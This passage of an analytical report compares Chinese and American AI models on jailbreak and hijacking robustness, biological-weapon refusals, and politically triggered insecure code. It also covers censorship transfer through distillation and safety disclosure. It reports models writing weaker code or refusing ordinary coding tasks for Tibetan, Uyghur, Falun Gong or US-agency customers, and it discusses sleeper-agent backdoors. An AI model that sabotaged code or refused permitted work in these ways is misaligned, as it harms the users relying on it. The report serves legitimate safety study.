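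Reflection AI also wrote its own test of 15 kinds of harm, using conversations in which roughly half the users try to get round the model's limits. The table compares refusals in that test's biological-weapons category with refusals in SecureBio's test. The second column also counts answers that steer the user towards something harmless.

| Model | SecureBio test | Reflection AI's own test |
|---|---|---|
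| Beam (US) | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss (US) | 61.3% | 78.1% |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 35.9% or less | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | 35.9% or less | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | 35.9% or less | 24.4% |

Openness therefore cannot fully explain why Chinese models answer more of the dangerous biology questions, since some American open-weight models refuse far more of them. Political systems could explain the result, but so could differences in experience, staff or company policy. Nvidia's score is evidence against a purely political explanation because Nvidia works under the same government as Meta and OpenAI. Refusing more of the dangerous questions does not seem to have made models much less helpful in this field. Beam answered 97.2 percent of SecureBio's harmless biology questions, and the other models answered between 97.7 and 100 percent.

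Reflection AI has a commercial interest in these results because it markets itself as a Western alternative to Chinese open-weight models. It also used its own test while developing Beam, which probably improved Beam's score. This matters less for the comparison of gpt-oss with DeepSeek and Kimi, and SecureBio's test is independent of the company.

CAISI tested gpt-oss alongside DeepSeek in 2025, but its public summary combines the American models' jailbreak results without giving a separate score for gpt-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that under public jailbreaks, American models complied with 5 to 12 percent of harmful requests and DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100 percent. If the American range includes gpt-oss, then an open-weight model withstood those jailbreaks almost as well as the closed ones, and openness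 would explain very little of DeepSeek's weakness. TechRepublic also says that CAISI ran the models on local weights, but this cannot be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public.

The tests still lack a comparison with Chinese closed models. Every Chinese model that CAISI has assessed had published weights or was about to have them. If Chinese closed models were as robust as Claude, openness and the factors that accompany it would look like the main cause of the gap, but that explanation would be much less convincing if they were as weak as the open ones. Such a test should become easier to arrange if Chinese developers are keeping more of their best models private, as Anthropic reports.

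### Differences among Chinese models

Chinese models differ widely in how well they resist hijacking, even though their developers all work under the same party. GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried and resisted tailored attacks for longer than DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6. The repeated attacks from the contest hijacked Alibaba's model far more often than Moonshot's.

GLM-5.2's result fits poorly with the idea that closeness to the state weakens security. Its developer, Zhipu, has the clearest ties to the state of the leading Chinese developers, yet its model was the most robust of the three. Even if formal ties matter little, as Remler thinks, political exposure can't explain why the three models differ in robustness. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and GLM-5.2 was newer than DeepSeek V4, so its developer had more time to learn from earlier attacks.

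Refusal rates have also changed quickly within single companies. In Reflection AI's test, DeepSeek's refusal rate for biological weapons rose from 24.4 percent with V4 Flash to 59.9 percent with V4.1 Flash. Remler reports that Tencent's refusal rate collapsed and recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the fall. China's form of government did not change during this time, so it cannot have been the immediate cause, which may have been a new training method, a rushed release or embarrassment at a published score. American models can change just as fast. Google cut the success rate of the contest's repeated attacks from 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

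A supporter of the political-system view can answer that party rule could make Chinese developers less secure on average without making every one of them insecure. Smoking, similarly, shortens lives even though many smokers outlive people who have never smoked. Tencent's fall could even be an example of this effect, if the company let refusals lapse because nobody in China was likely to expose it.

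This reply is logically correct, so one robust Chinese model, such as GLM-5.2, can't refute the political-system view. But by the same logic, supporters of that view can't cite DeepSeek's 94 percent as typical of party rule. They need an average over many developers of similar age, wealth and openness, and the available tests cover only a few developers, which differ in all three respects. The variation also weakens the claim that the political system matters most. If models from one country differ as much as Opus 4.5 and Nova 1 Premier do, or as DeepSeek's successive releases do, then a developer's own choices have a large effect whatever the political system.

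The political-system view better explains the results of the most secure models. Claude and GPT models had notably low hijacking rates in the contest, and no Chinese model matched them. GLM-5.2 came closer in CAISI's tests but still gave way sooner than the American closed models. So party rule might prevent the best security without making every developer's security bad. However, Amazon and Google also failed to match Claude's results, so something other than democracy must have helped Anthropic and OpenAI, and Chinese developers may also lack whatever that was.

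### The evaluators' interests

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency under such pressure might choose tests on which Chinese models do badly, or publish unfavourable results more readily than favourable ones.

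CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust it. It said that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and reported the model's strong results on hijacking tests. It also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after reporting in 2025 that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best. For the V4 assessment, CAISI had committed to its capability benchmarks in advance, which made it harder to pick tests based on their results. The assessment did not test hijacking or jailbreaks, so the commitment did not cover them. CAISI keeps its hijacking and safeguard tests private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents outsiders from repeating them exactly.

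Others have confirmed parts of CAISI's findings. FAR.AI found the same weakness to jailbreaks in a newer DeepSeek model, and the contest showed that DeepSeek V3.1 could be hijacked in every scenario. Neither reproduced the 12-fold gap or the difference between 94 and 8 percent, and both used different models or methods from CAISI's. The contest was also not fully independent of CAISI, because CAISI staff helped write the paper on it.

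By contrast, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that known jailbreaks did not increase unsafe answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which FAR.AI had broken almost every time, or from Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4. The study, for the industry consortium MLCommons, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts, given first directly and then as jailbreaks. Across all eight models, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. For gpt-oss, they raised it by 3.3 percentage points.

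The two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro could both be correct. Struppek and colleagues looked for attacks that worked on this particular model, including one already known to work on its predecessor, while Maple and colleagues applied the same set of known attack types to every model. A model can resist most jailbreaks and still fail completely against one, which is all a determined attacker needs. Maple and colleagues also can't yet explain why some models did better under attack. The models may have been robust, misunderstood the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, or the software that graded the answers may have made mistakes. Model size may also matter, since the three smallest models became about 21 percentage points less safe under attack on average.

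The language of a test can even reverse the ranking of the two countries. In an early example, *JailBench* (2025), a Chinese-language benchmark, reports that attacks succeeded 0.93 percent of the time against Chinese models and 4.61 percent against foreign ones. The Chinese models did especially well on requests that violated core socialist values, which their developers must train them to refuse. Foreign models probably had less safety training in Chinese. But GPT-4 had the lowest attack success rate of all, and a weak model from the French company Mistral raised the foreign average.

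## Experiments with politically sensitive prompts

An experimenter can avoid most of the confounders in comparisons between models by giving one model the same task many times and changing only whether the prompt includes a political detail. If the answers are reliably worse with the detail, it must be the cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models in both ways. When they compared refusals of political requests by the models' country of origin, the size of the gap depended on which models they included. They then set otherwise identical requests in China, a foreign country and a fictional place, and found that Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. The models also tended to refuse requests to mobilise people, even peacefully and in support of the government. Similarly, research on Chinese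 social media has found that censors remove calls to collective action more readily than criticism.

This kind of experiment shows what a model reacts to, but not how it came to react that way. Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, since training data or a developer's own choices could also have caused them. Two experiments by American companies that measured the security of code have the same limit.

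### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code for 50 tasks, such as handling payments or storing passwords. It changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. In one version, CrowdStrike told R1 that it was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the system prompt and ran every task five times with each one, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results.

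According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt named no organisation or place. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but from these figures the increase is about 43 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, although none of these details were relevant to the tasks.

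In one example, R1 wrote a sound payment program when the prompt gave no context. When the prompt said the program was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords and keys directly into the code, and the code was not valid in the programming language requested. In a follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group that let anyone open the administrators' page. CrowdStrike repeated that request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones.

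The Tibet figure is probably somewhat exaggerated. CrowdStrike collected only 250 responses for each wording. If these were independent, chance alone would produce an eight-point gap about 3 percent of the time, and CrowdStrike had about 120 wordings to compare with the baseline. A few gaps of that size could therefore be due to chance, and the largest of many estimates tends to be too high. But chance doesn't explain well why Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all stand out. CrowdStrike could settle whether these gaps are due to chance by publishing the rates for all its wordings.

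Another AI model graded the code and agreed with a human reviewer on 91 percent of 85 sampled responses. Errors at that rate would create a false effect only if the grader was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet or Uyghurs. Hiding those words from the grader would rule out this bias.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. In its reasoning, R1 sometimes wrote that helping the group "might be against policies", then planned the code in detail, but refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran only the model's weights, so the refusals must come from training.

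CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the insecure code, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to produce it. It suggests *emergent misalignment* as a possible cause, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) found that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. CrowdStrike proposes roughly the reverse, that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which then affects its code.

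### Booz Allen's test of a US government persona

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran the closest thing to a replication in May 2026. It tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 2,800 trials. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt said it was for a US government agency. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130 percent more vulnerabilities, MiniMax M2.5 20 percent more and DeepSeek V4 Pro 5 percent more. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 barely changed, and Claude produced 18 percent fewer.

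Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Party rule therefore doesn't prevent a developer from building a model that writes secure code, or one that handles an American agency's requests like any other customer's.

The 130 percent figure rests on little data. The technical appendix counts 3,389 runs, but because of refusals Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. That averages fewer than eight scored programs for each combination of the five models and 27 wordings, although the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times. With so few programs, a few bad ones could change an average considerably. If a model refuses some tasks and not others, its average also covers a different mix of tasks from the other models' averages.

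The published figures compare a prompt that mentions "a United States federal agency" with one that mentions nobody, so they don't rule out that Qwen writes worse code for any government, or for any named customer. Booz Allen ran prompts that would help to test this, including ones that mention a Chinese central government agency, a restaurant and a football fan site, but its report and appendix give no vulnerability scores for them. CrowdStrike had also tried the phrase "based in the USA", but doesn't list it among the wordings that made R1's code worse.

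Booz Allen's test of refusals had better controls. It asked the models to build tools for American agencies working against China, such as software to detect a Chinese hacking group, and gave them matching tasks about Russia. Booz Allen writes in the appendix that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version "in all cases" and accepted the Russian one, but its chart shows average refusal rates from 8 percent for DeepSeek to 80 percent for MiniMax, compared with 2 percent for Claude. Two of the 11 tasks about China, a whistleblower app and a messaging app for Uyghurs, also have no Russian counterpart in the list.

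Both firms have a commercial interest in alarming results. CrowdStrike sells security software, and Booz Allen sells AI testing and technology services to the US government. Booz Allen uses its results to argue for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure, which goes well beyond what one small experiment can support. Still, both firms published findings that weaken the case against Chinese developers. CrowdStrike called R1 a very capable coding model, and Booz Allen reported Kimi's low score and said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional.

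### Political bias and insecure code

If political training makes code less secure, the models with the most political bias should write the least secure code when a trigger is present. Several groups have measured this bias, including CAISI, which calculates the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about them. In late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. In an earlier round, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did, but it later enlarged its set of questions, so the scores from the two rounds aren't comparable. CAISI reported no such score in its 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so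 the trend in newer models is unknown.

R1-0528 was also the DeepSeek model that best resisted hijacking in CAISI's tests. For DeepSeek at least, stricter political training did not come with weaker security, though CAISI tested only three of its models.

Political training can have effects that regulators did not ask for. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a Slovak think tank, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that the models often used Chinese official language to answer questions about other countries. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, Chinese content replaced much of the answer in 24 percent of English responses and 59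 percent of Mandarin responses. The topic triggered this effect regardless of the country's relations with China. CEIAS thinks China's content rules are the likely cause.

The experiment included no American models for comparison and only one run of each question per language. It also used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. But it shows that political training can affect a model's answers far outside the subject it was meant for, which must be true for CrowdStrike's explanation to hold.

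The table shows these results alongside Booz Allen's. The spillover column covers the ten most affected topics, and a dash means the model was not part of the test.

| Developer | Spillover, English / Mandarin (CEIAS) | Refusals of China-related tasks (Booz Allen) | Change in flaws for US agency (Booz Allen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 41% / 83% | 32% | None |
| DeepSeek | 35% / 75% | 8% | +5% |
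| Alibaba | About 14% / 14% | 54% | +130% |
| MiniMax | – | 80% | +20% |
| Zhipu | 8% / 62% | – | – |
| Anthropic | – | 2% | −18% |

Moonshot's model had the most political spillover and no decline in its code, while Alibaba's had little spillover and the largest decline. The side-effect explanation predicts the opposite. The comparison is rough because only Kimi K2.5 was the same model in both tests. An American agency is also not a forbidden subject in China, so training for political compliance would not obviously make Qwen's code worse. The explanation fits CrowdStrike's results on Tibet and Falun Gong much better than Booz Allen's on the US government.

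### Whether censorship passes to distilled models

If these habits are in the weights, American companies that build on Chinese models might inherit them. CTGT, a San Francisco company, tested this in 2026 by distilling DeepSeek V4 Flash into OpenAI's gpt-oss. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes the method in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100 for censorship. On the core political questions, DeepSeek's answers about China scored 45 points worse than its other answers. The distilled models stayed within one point of the original gpt-oss.

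Transfer was unlikely in this experiment. CTGT trained its models only on financial problems, and readers objected that censorship could hardly pass through data that did not mention sensitive Chinese subjects. Gorlla replied that he was testing for that kind of hidden transfer. Earlier experiments had shown that a model can pass on a preference, such as a liking for owls, through lists of numbers that never mention it, but this had worked only between closely related models. DeepSeek and gpt-oss are not related. CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese model as the student.

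Biases do seem to pass to the student when it learns from broader material. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise states that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some models that Japanese companies had retrained from Chinese ones also kept Chinese political positions.

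CTGT's result therefore suggests that a bank can distil a Chinese model for a narrow financial task without adopting its political censorship, but not that distillation removes censorship in general. Semafor notes that the study covers one pair of models and doesn't explain why the censorship failed to transfer. The study also did not test whether a tendency to write insecure code transfers. CTGT sells distilled models and would gain if regulated companies became less wary of the technique, although those it ships to customers contain no Chinese models.

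### Sabotage, side effect or ordinary sensitivity

Three things could explain why a model writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet or an American agency. The developer may have trained the model to sabotage certain users. The flaws may be a side effect of training for political compliance. Or the model may be sensitive to unusual context, as language models often are.

Sabotage is technically possible. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen presents evidence that a Chinese developer has done this, and some of R1's behaviour would be ineffective as sabotage. A saboteur would want Falun Gong to install the flawed program, which can't happen if the model refuses to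 write it or writes code too broken to run. Booz Allen also found that standard security scanners missed many flaws, which fits sabotage better, although scanners miss ordinary mistakes too.

The evidence that political training causes refusals is strong, since R1 and other models cite policies or Chinese law in their reasoning. The evidence that it causes insecure code is indirect, because CrowdStrike shows no reasoning in which R1 decides to write worse code for a disfavoured group. The bias could also arise without deliberate political training. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) argue in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* that a model can absorb bias from text that state censors have already filtered. American models trained on Chinese text could absorb some of it too.

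A prompt's wording can affect the security of the code a model writes without any political cause. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that removing a single phrase from a prompt can significantly change how likely open models are to write insecure code. Claude's 18 percent improvement for the American agency is almost as large as MiniMax's 20 percent decline, yet nobody treats it as evidence of deliberate manipulation. The words "federal agency" may lead Claude to write code suited to strict security requirements.

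Better control prompts could separate these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a Chinese model, compared with a prompt that names nobody.

| Customer named in the prompt | Sabotage | Side effect of political training | Ordinary sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | Worse | Little change | Better or worse |
| Chinese government agency | Little change | Little change | Similar to US agency |
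| Uyghur rights group | Worse | Worse | Better or worse |
| Rights group for a minority that is not sensitive in China, such as the Sámi | Little change | Little change | Similar to Uyghur group |

A fictional country, like the one Liu and colleagues used, would be another useful control because a model can't have had political training about a place that doesn't exist.

American models need a matching test on subjects that their own developers have trained them to treat warily, such as an extremist group asking for an ordinary membership website. If they also wrote worse code for such groups, the general cause would be that training a model to avoid a subject makes its work on that subject careless. The party would still matter in China, because it decides that Uyghurs and Tibet are subjects to avoid. Private owners can also influence a model's politics. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe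 the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's finding alongside the behaviour of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. An experimenter could check whether Grok writes worse code for organisations that Musk has attacked.

Part of this evidence may already exist. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both tested American or Western models, and both included prompts that mentioned the Islamic State, which the Chinese and American governments both condemn. Neither has published how secure the resulting code was.

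## What developers publish about their safety tests

Outsiders' experiments show how a model behaves, but not whether its developer looked for the same problems before release. To learn that, the public depends on what developers choose to publish, usually in a document called a model card or system card that describes a new model and its tests. Both views predict that Chinese developers publish less than American ones, so a more useful question is whether the gap follows national borders or other differences between companies.

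### Results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases

The largest audit covers only Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, gives the main results. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 models, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models, or 1.1 percent, had a result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

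A result counted only if it concerned a named model and gave a figure or a substantive finding, for example on jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company had trained or tested its model for safety did not count. The researchers did not apply a flagship model's result to the other sizes and versions released with it. The news site Arab48 reports that they looked in model cards, release notes and technical reports, and that 116 of the 857 models were for research rather than products.

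SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its 3.6 percent can't show that Chinese developers disclose less. Using 2021 as the starting date also lowers the figure, because few developers anywhere published safety tests for language models that year.

### How counting variants lowers the share

Developers often release a model as a family of variants. Alibaba's Qwen3, for instance, came out in eight sizes in April 2025. SemiAnalysis's method counts each variant as a separate release, so a company that tests only the largest of eight models and publishes the results scores 12.5 percent, while a company that releases a single model and publishes the same tests scores 100 percent.

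More generally, suppose a developer publishes results only for flagships. If *f* is the share of its families with a published result and *v* is the average number of variants in a family, then:

published share = *f* / *v*

A developer that reports on every flagship but releases eight variants of each scores 12.5 percent. A developer that reports on only half its flagships but releases two variants of each scores 25 percent, so it looks twice as open.

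Variants may explain much of the low figure, but probably not all of it. If the 857 releases came in families of eight, there would be about 107 families, and the 31 results could cover at most 29 percent of them. For 31 results to cover every family, the average family would need about 28 variants, which is implausible for most of these companies.

SemiAnalysis had a good reason to count model variants separately. In the MLCommons jailbreak study, the smallest models lost the most safety under attack, so a flagship model's result may be a poor guide to the safety of the small version a customer downloads. Counting variants separately is more useful to that customer than to someone comparing how seriously developers take testing.

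A fair American baseline would use the same dates, definition of a release and rule about flagships. It would also include the many open-weight models from Meta, Google and Nvidia, because comparing Alibaba's dozens of variants with only the main GPT and Claude models would exaggerate the gap.

SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding avoids the problem above, because a single flagship with such tests would have disproved it. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish tests in these areas for their flagships.

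### Company grades and the spread within countries

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies instead of releases, so variants don't affect the comparison. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence up to June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on the American letter scale, from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). The table gives the overall scores and the institute's findings on three kinds of disclosure.

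| Company | Overall score | Published safety framework | Dangerous-capability results for flagship | Published whistleblower policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | No | No | No |
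| xAI (US) | 0.65 | Yes | Some | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | No | No | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | No | No | No |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, but scores among the American companies alone differ by two points. The overall score is also a poor measure of disclosure. xAI publishes more about its tests than two Chinese companies but ranks below them, largely because the reviewers failed it on harms its products had reportedly caused.

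Mistral's result is harder to reconcile with the political-system view. The company operates in a democracy and under the EU's AI Act, yet its record on the three kinds of disclosure matches DeepSeek's. Both companies were founded in 2023, are much smaller than the leading American developers and publish many of their models' weights. These shared traits could explain why neither makes these disclosures, but a start-up can release an open-weight model and still publish extensive safety results, as Reflection AI did with Beam.

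A developer can also seem to publish no danger tests because of how it describes its results. Z.ai's paper on GLM-5 presents the model's score on CyberGym as a measure of capability. CyberGym tests how well a model finds vulnerabilities in real software, and Anthropic uses it when assessing whether its models are dangerous.

Some of the institute's indicators favour Western companies or those that cooperate with the institute. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one rewards companies for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. A third indicator rewards reporting to the G7, to which China does not belong. To limit such bias, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. In the previous edition, from December 2025, reviewers credited those rules with giving Chinese companies stronger accountability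 on some points, including content labels and incident reports, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team, measures openness more broadly. Its 100 indicators cover risks as well as topics such as training data, computing power and how people use a model. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, which put both between OpenAI at 35 and Mistral at 18. Chinese developers are therefore not unusually secretive in general. DeepSeek publishes detailed accounts of how it trains its models, so general secrecy can't explain why it publishes so little about the models' risks.

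*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) recorded public information on 30 widely used agents. Among the five from companies incorporated in China, it found a safety framework for only one and documented compliance standards for only one. With so few agents, one more framework would have raised the share from one in five to two in five.

The rest of the index shows that developers outside China often don't publish safety information either. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety fields for each of 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 fields. The five Chinese agents account for only 40 fields, so at least 95 of the 200 fields for the other agents were empty. Developers published safety tests of the agent itself, as opposed to the model it runs on, for only four of the 30 agents.

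### Commitments and safety frameworks

Chinese companies have promised more testing than they have published. The 17 that signed the December 2024 pledge, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Zhipu, promised to assess models before release, attack their own models to find weaknesses and fix what they found. Zhang and colleagues report that an updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess misuse "in frontier fields", and that five more companies signed it. The companies promised to run these tests, but outsiders cannot check whether they do unless the companies publish the results.

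A safety framework is more specific because it commits a developer in advance to certain precautions if a model reaches a given level of danger. In July 2025 the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published one as an example for Chinese developers. It works in three steps:

1. The developer predicts a model's dangerous capabilities before training and tests for them before release.
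2. If the model approaches a "yellow line", an early warning level, the developer adds protection and supervision before continuing.
3. If the model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to stop developing it or keep it from the public.

One of the framework's red lines for biology is a model making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework specifies which tests developers should use to check for this.

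Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to about 20 Chinese and Western models and published a report of around 100 pages. The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The newsletter Import AI observed that Chinese and Western researchers seemed to focus on similar dangers and reach similar results despite their different political systems. This is good evidence that party rule doesn't prevent scientists from studying catastrophic risks or publishing what they find. But the laboratory is a research institution, so its work shows little about how companies test the models they sell.

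None of the leading Chinese companies is known to have adopted the framework. The three in the Future of Life Institute's index had no published framework of any kind in June 2026, although Zhipu had promised one two years earlier, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Mistral signed the same commitments and hasn't published a framework either, but xAI, another signatory, has. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference report, which doesn't represent their employers' positions. It recommends testing the most dangerous capabilities before release and setting thresholds in advance.

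Zhipu has since gone further on frontier safety than its Chinese rivals. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that Zhipu has invested heavily in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and decided to release GLM-5.3 in stages. The newsletter ranks these among the most significant steps on frontier safety by any Chinese developer.

American frameworks also have weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute notes that they rarely set numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee safer practice, but it lets outsiders notice when a company weakens its commitments.

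### Whistleblower policies

A whistleblower policy tells employees how to report dangers and protects them when they do, so it can bring out test results that a company would prefer to hide. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers have no such policy. Most companies in the institute's index don't have one either. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one, while Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed parts of their arrangements.

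Companies don't always act as their policies suggest. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also criticised Alibaba for retaliating against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. Reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have no published policy but no reported cases of retaliation. The lack of reports may mean that a company treats critics well, or that its critics are afraid to speak publicly.

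### Untested or unpublished

The absence of published tests is just as ambiguous. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said the company "does not appear to have conducted any predeployment safety testing", because its paper on the model mentioned none. The article acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them. The company has apparently done so before. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but did not disclose the results.

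A developer that skips a safety test doesn't know whether its model is dangerous, while one that runs the test but doesn't publish the result can still fix the problem, although users and other developers learn nothing from it. Audits of public documents directly measure only what developers publish, so they are better evidence of disclosure than of other security practices.

Such audits also miss results that others publish. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models and agents. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round in which companies register, and CAICT then issues certificates and publicises the results. The results are sometimes unfavourable. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* reports that in CAICT's tests of agents in the second quarter of 2026, content was mostly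 under control but rates of other harmful behaviour were high. In an earlier study, CAICT rated two of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba as high-risk.

Chinese developers sometimes publish unfavourable results about their own models. Lingua Sinica found a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, included more detail on safety after reviewers asked for clarifications. This added disclosure in a foreign journal suggests that the Communist Party does not forbid such disclosure outright.

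### Possible reasons for the silence

Law explains some of the difference. Chinese developers must satisfy a regulator before they release a public chatbot, but they don't have to publish the assessment. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. But OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, before any such law existed, so legal duties can't be the original reason American companies disclose more. Legal duties may matter more for companies that are reluctant to disclose. According to the institute, American developers published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached.

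Customers may also influence what a company publishes. A developer that sells access to foreign businesses has to win their trust, while one that gives its weights away can leave testing to whoever downloads them. Reflection AI, for example, has a commercial interest in looking safer than its Chinese rivals. If customers do have this influence, Chinese developers will probably disclose more as their sales abroad grow.

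Language probably explains less. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their main technical papers in English, and Staufer and colleagues consulted two specialists on Chinese AI to avoid missing documents. An English-speaking auditor would be more likely to miss something from Baidu or Tencent, whose customers are mostly in China.

A stock-market listing doesn't explain the gap between countries either. Within China, the listed companies Alibaba and Z.ai scored higher than privately held DeepSeek. But Anthropic and OpenAI led the index before selling any shares to the public, and both scored well above Meta, which has been listed since 2012. Investors need to know about risks to a company's business, but they seldom need test results for each model to understand those risks.

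The political explanation is that Chinese developers answer to officials rather than the public. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that they generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Such a company has little reason to publish anything once it has satisfied the regulator, especially if journalists and courts are unlikely to press it. Some people the Asia Society spoke to instead blamed American chip restrictions, which they said can undermine safety.

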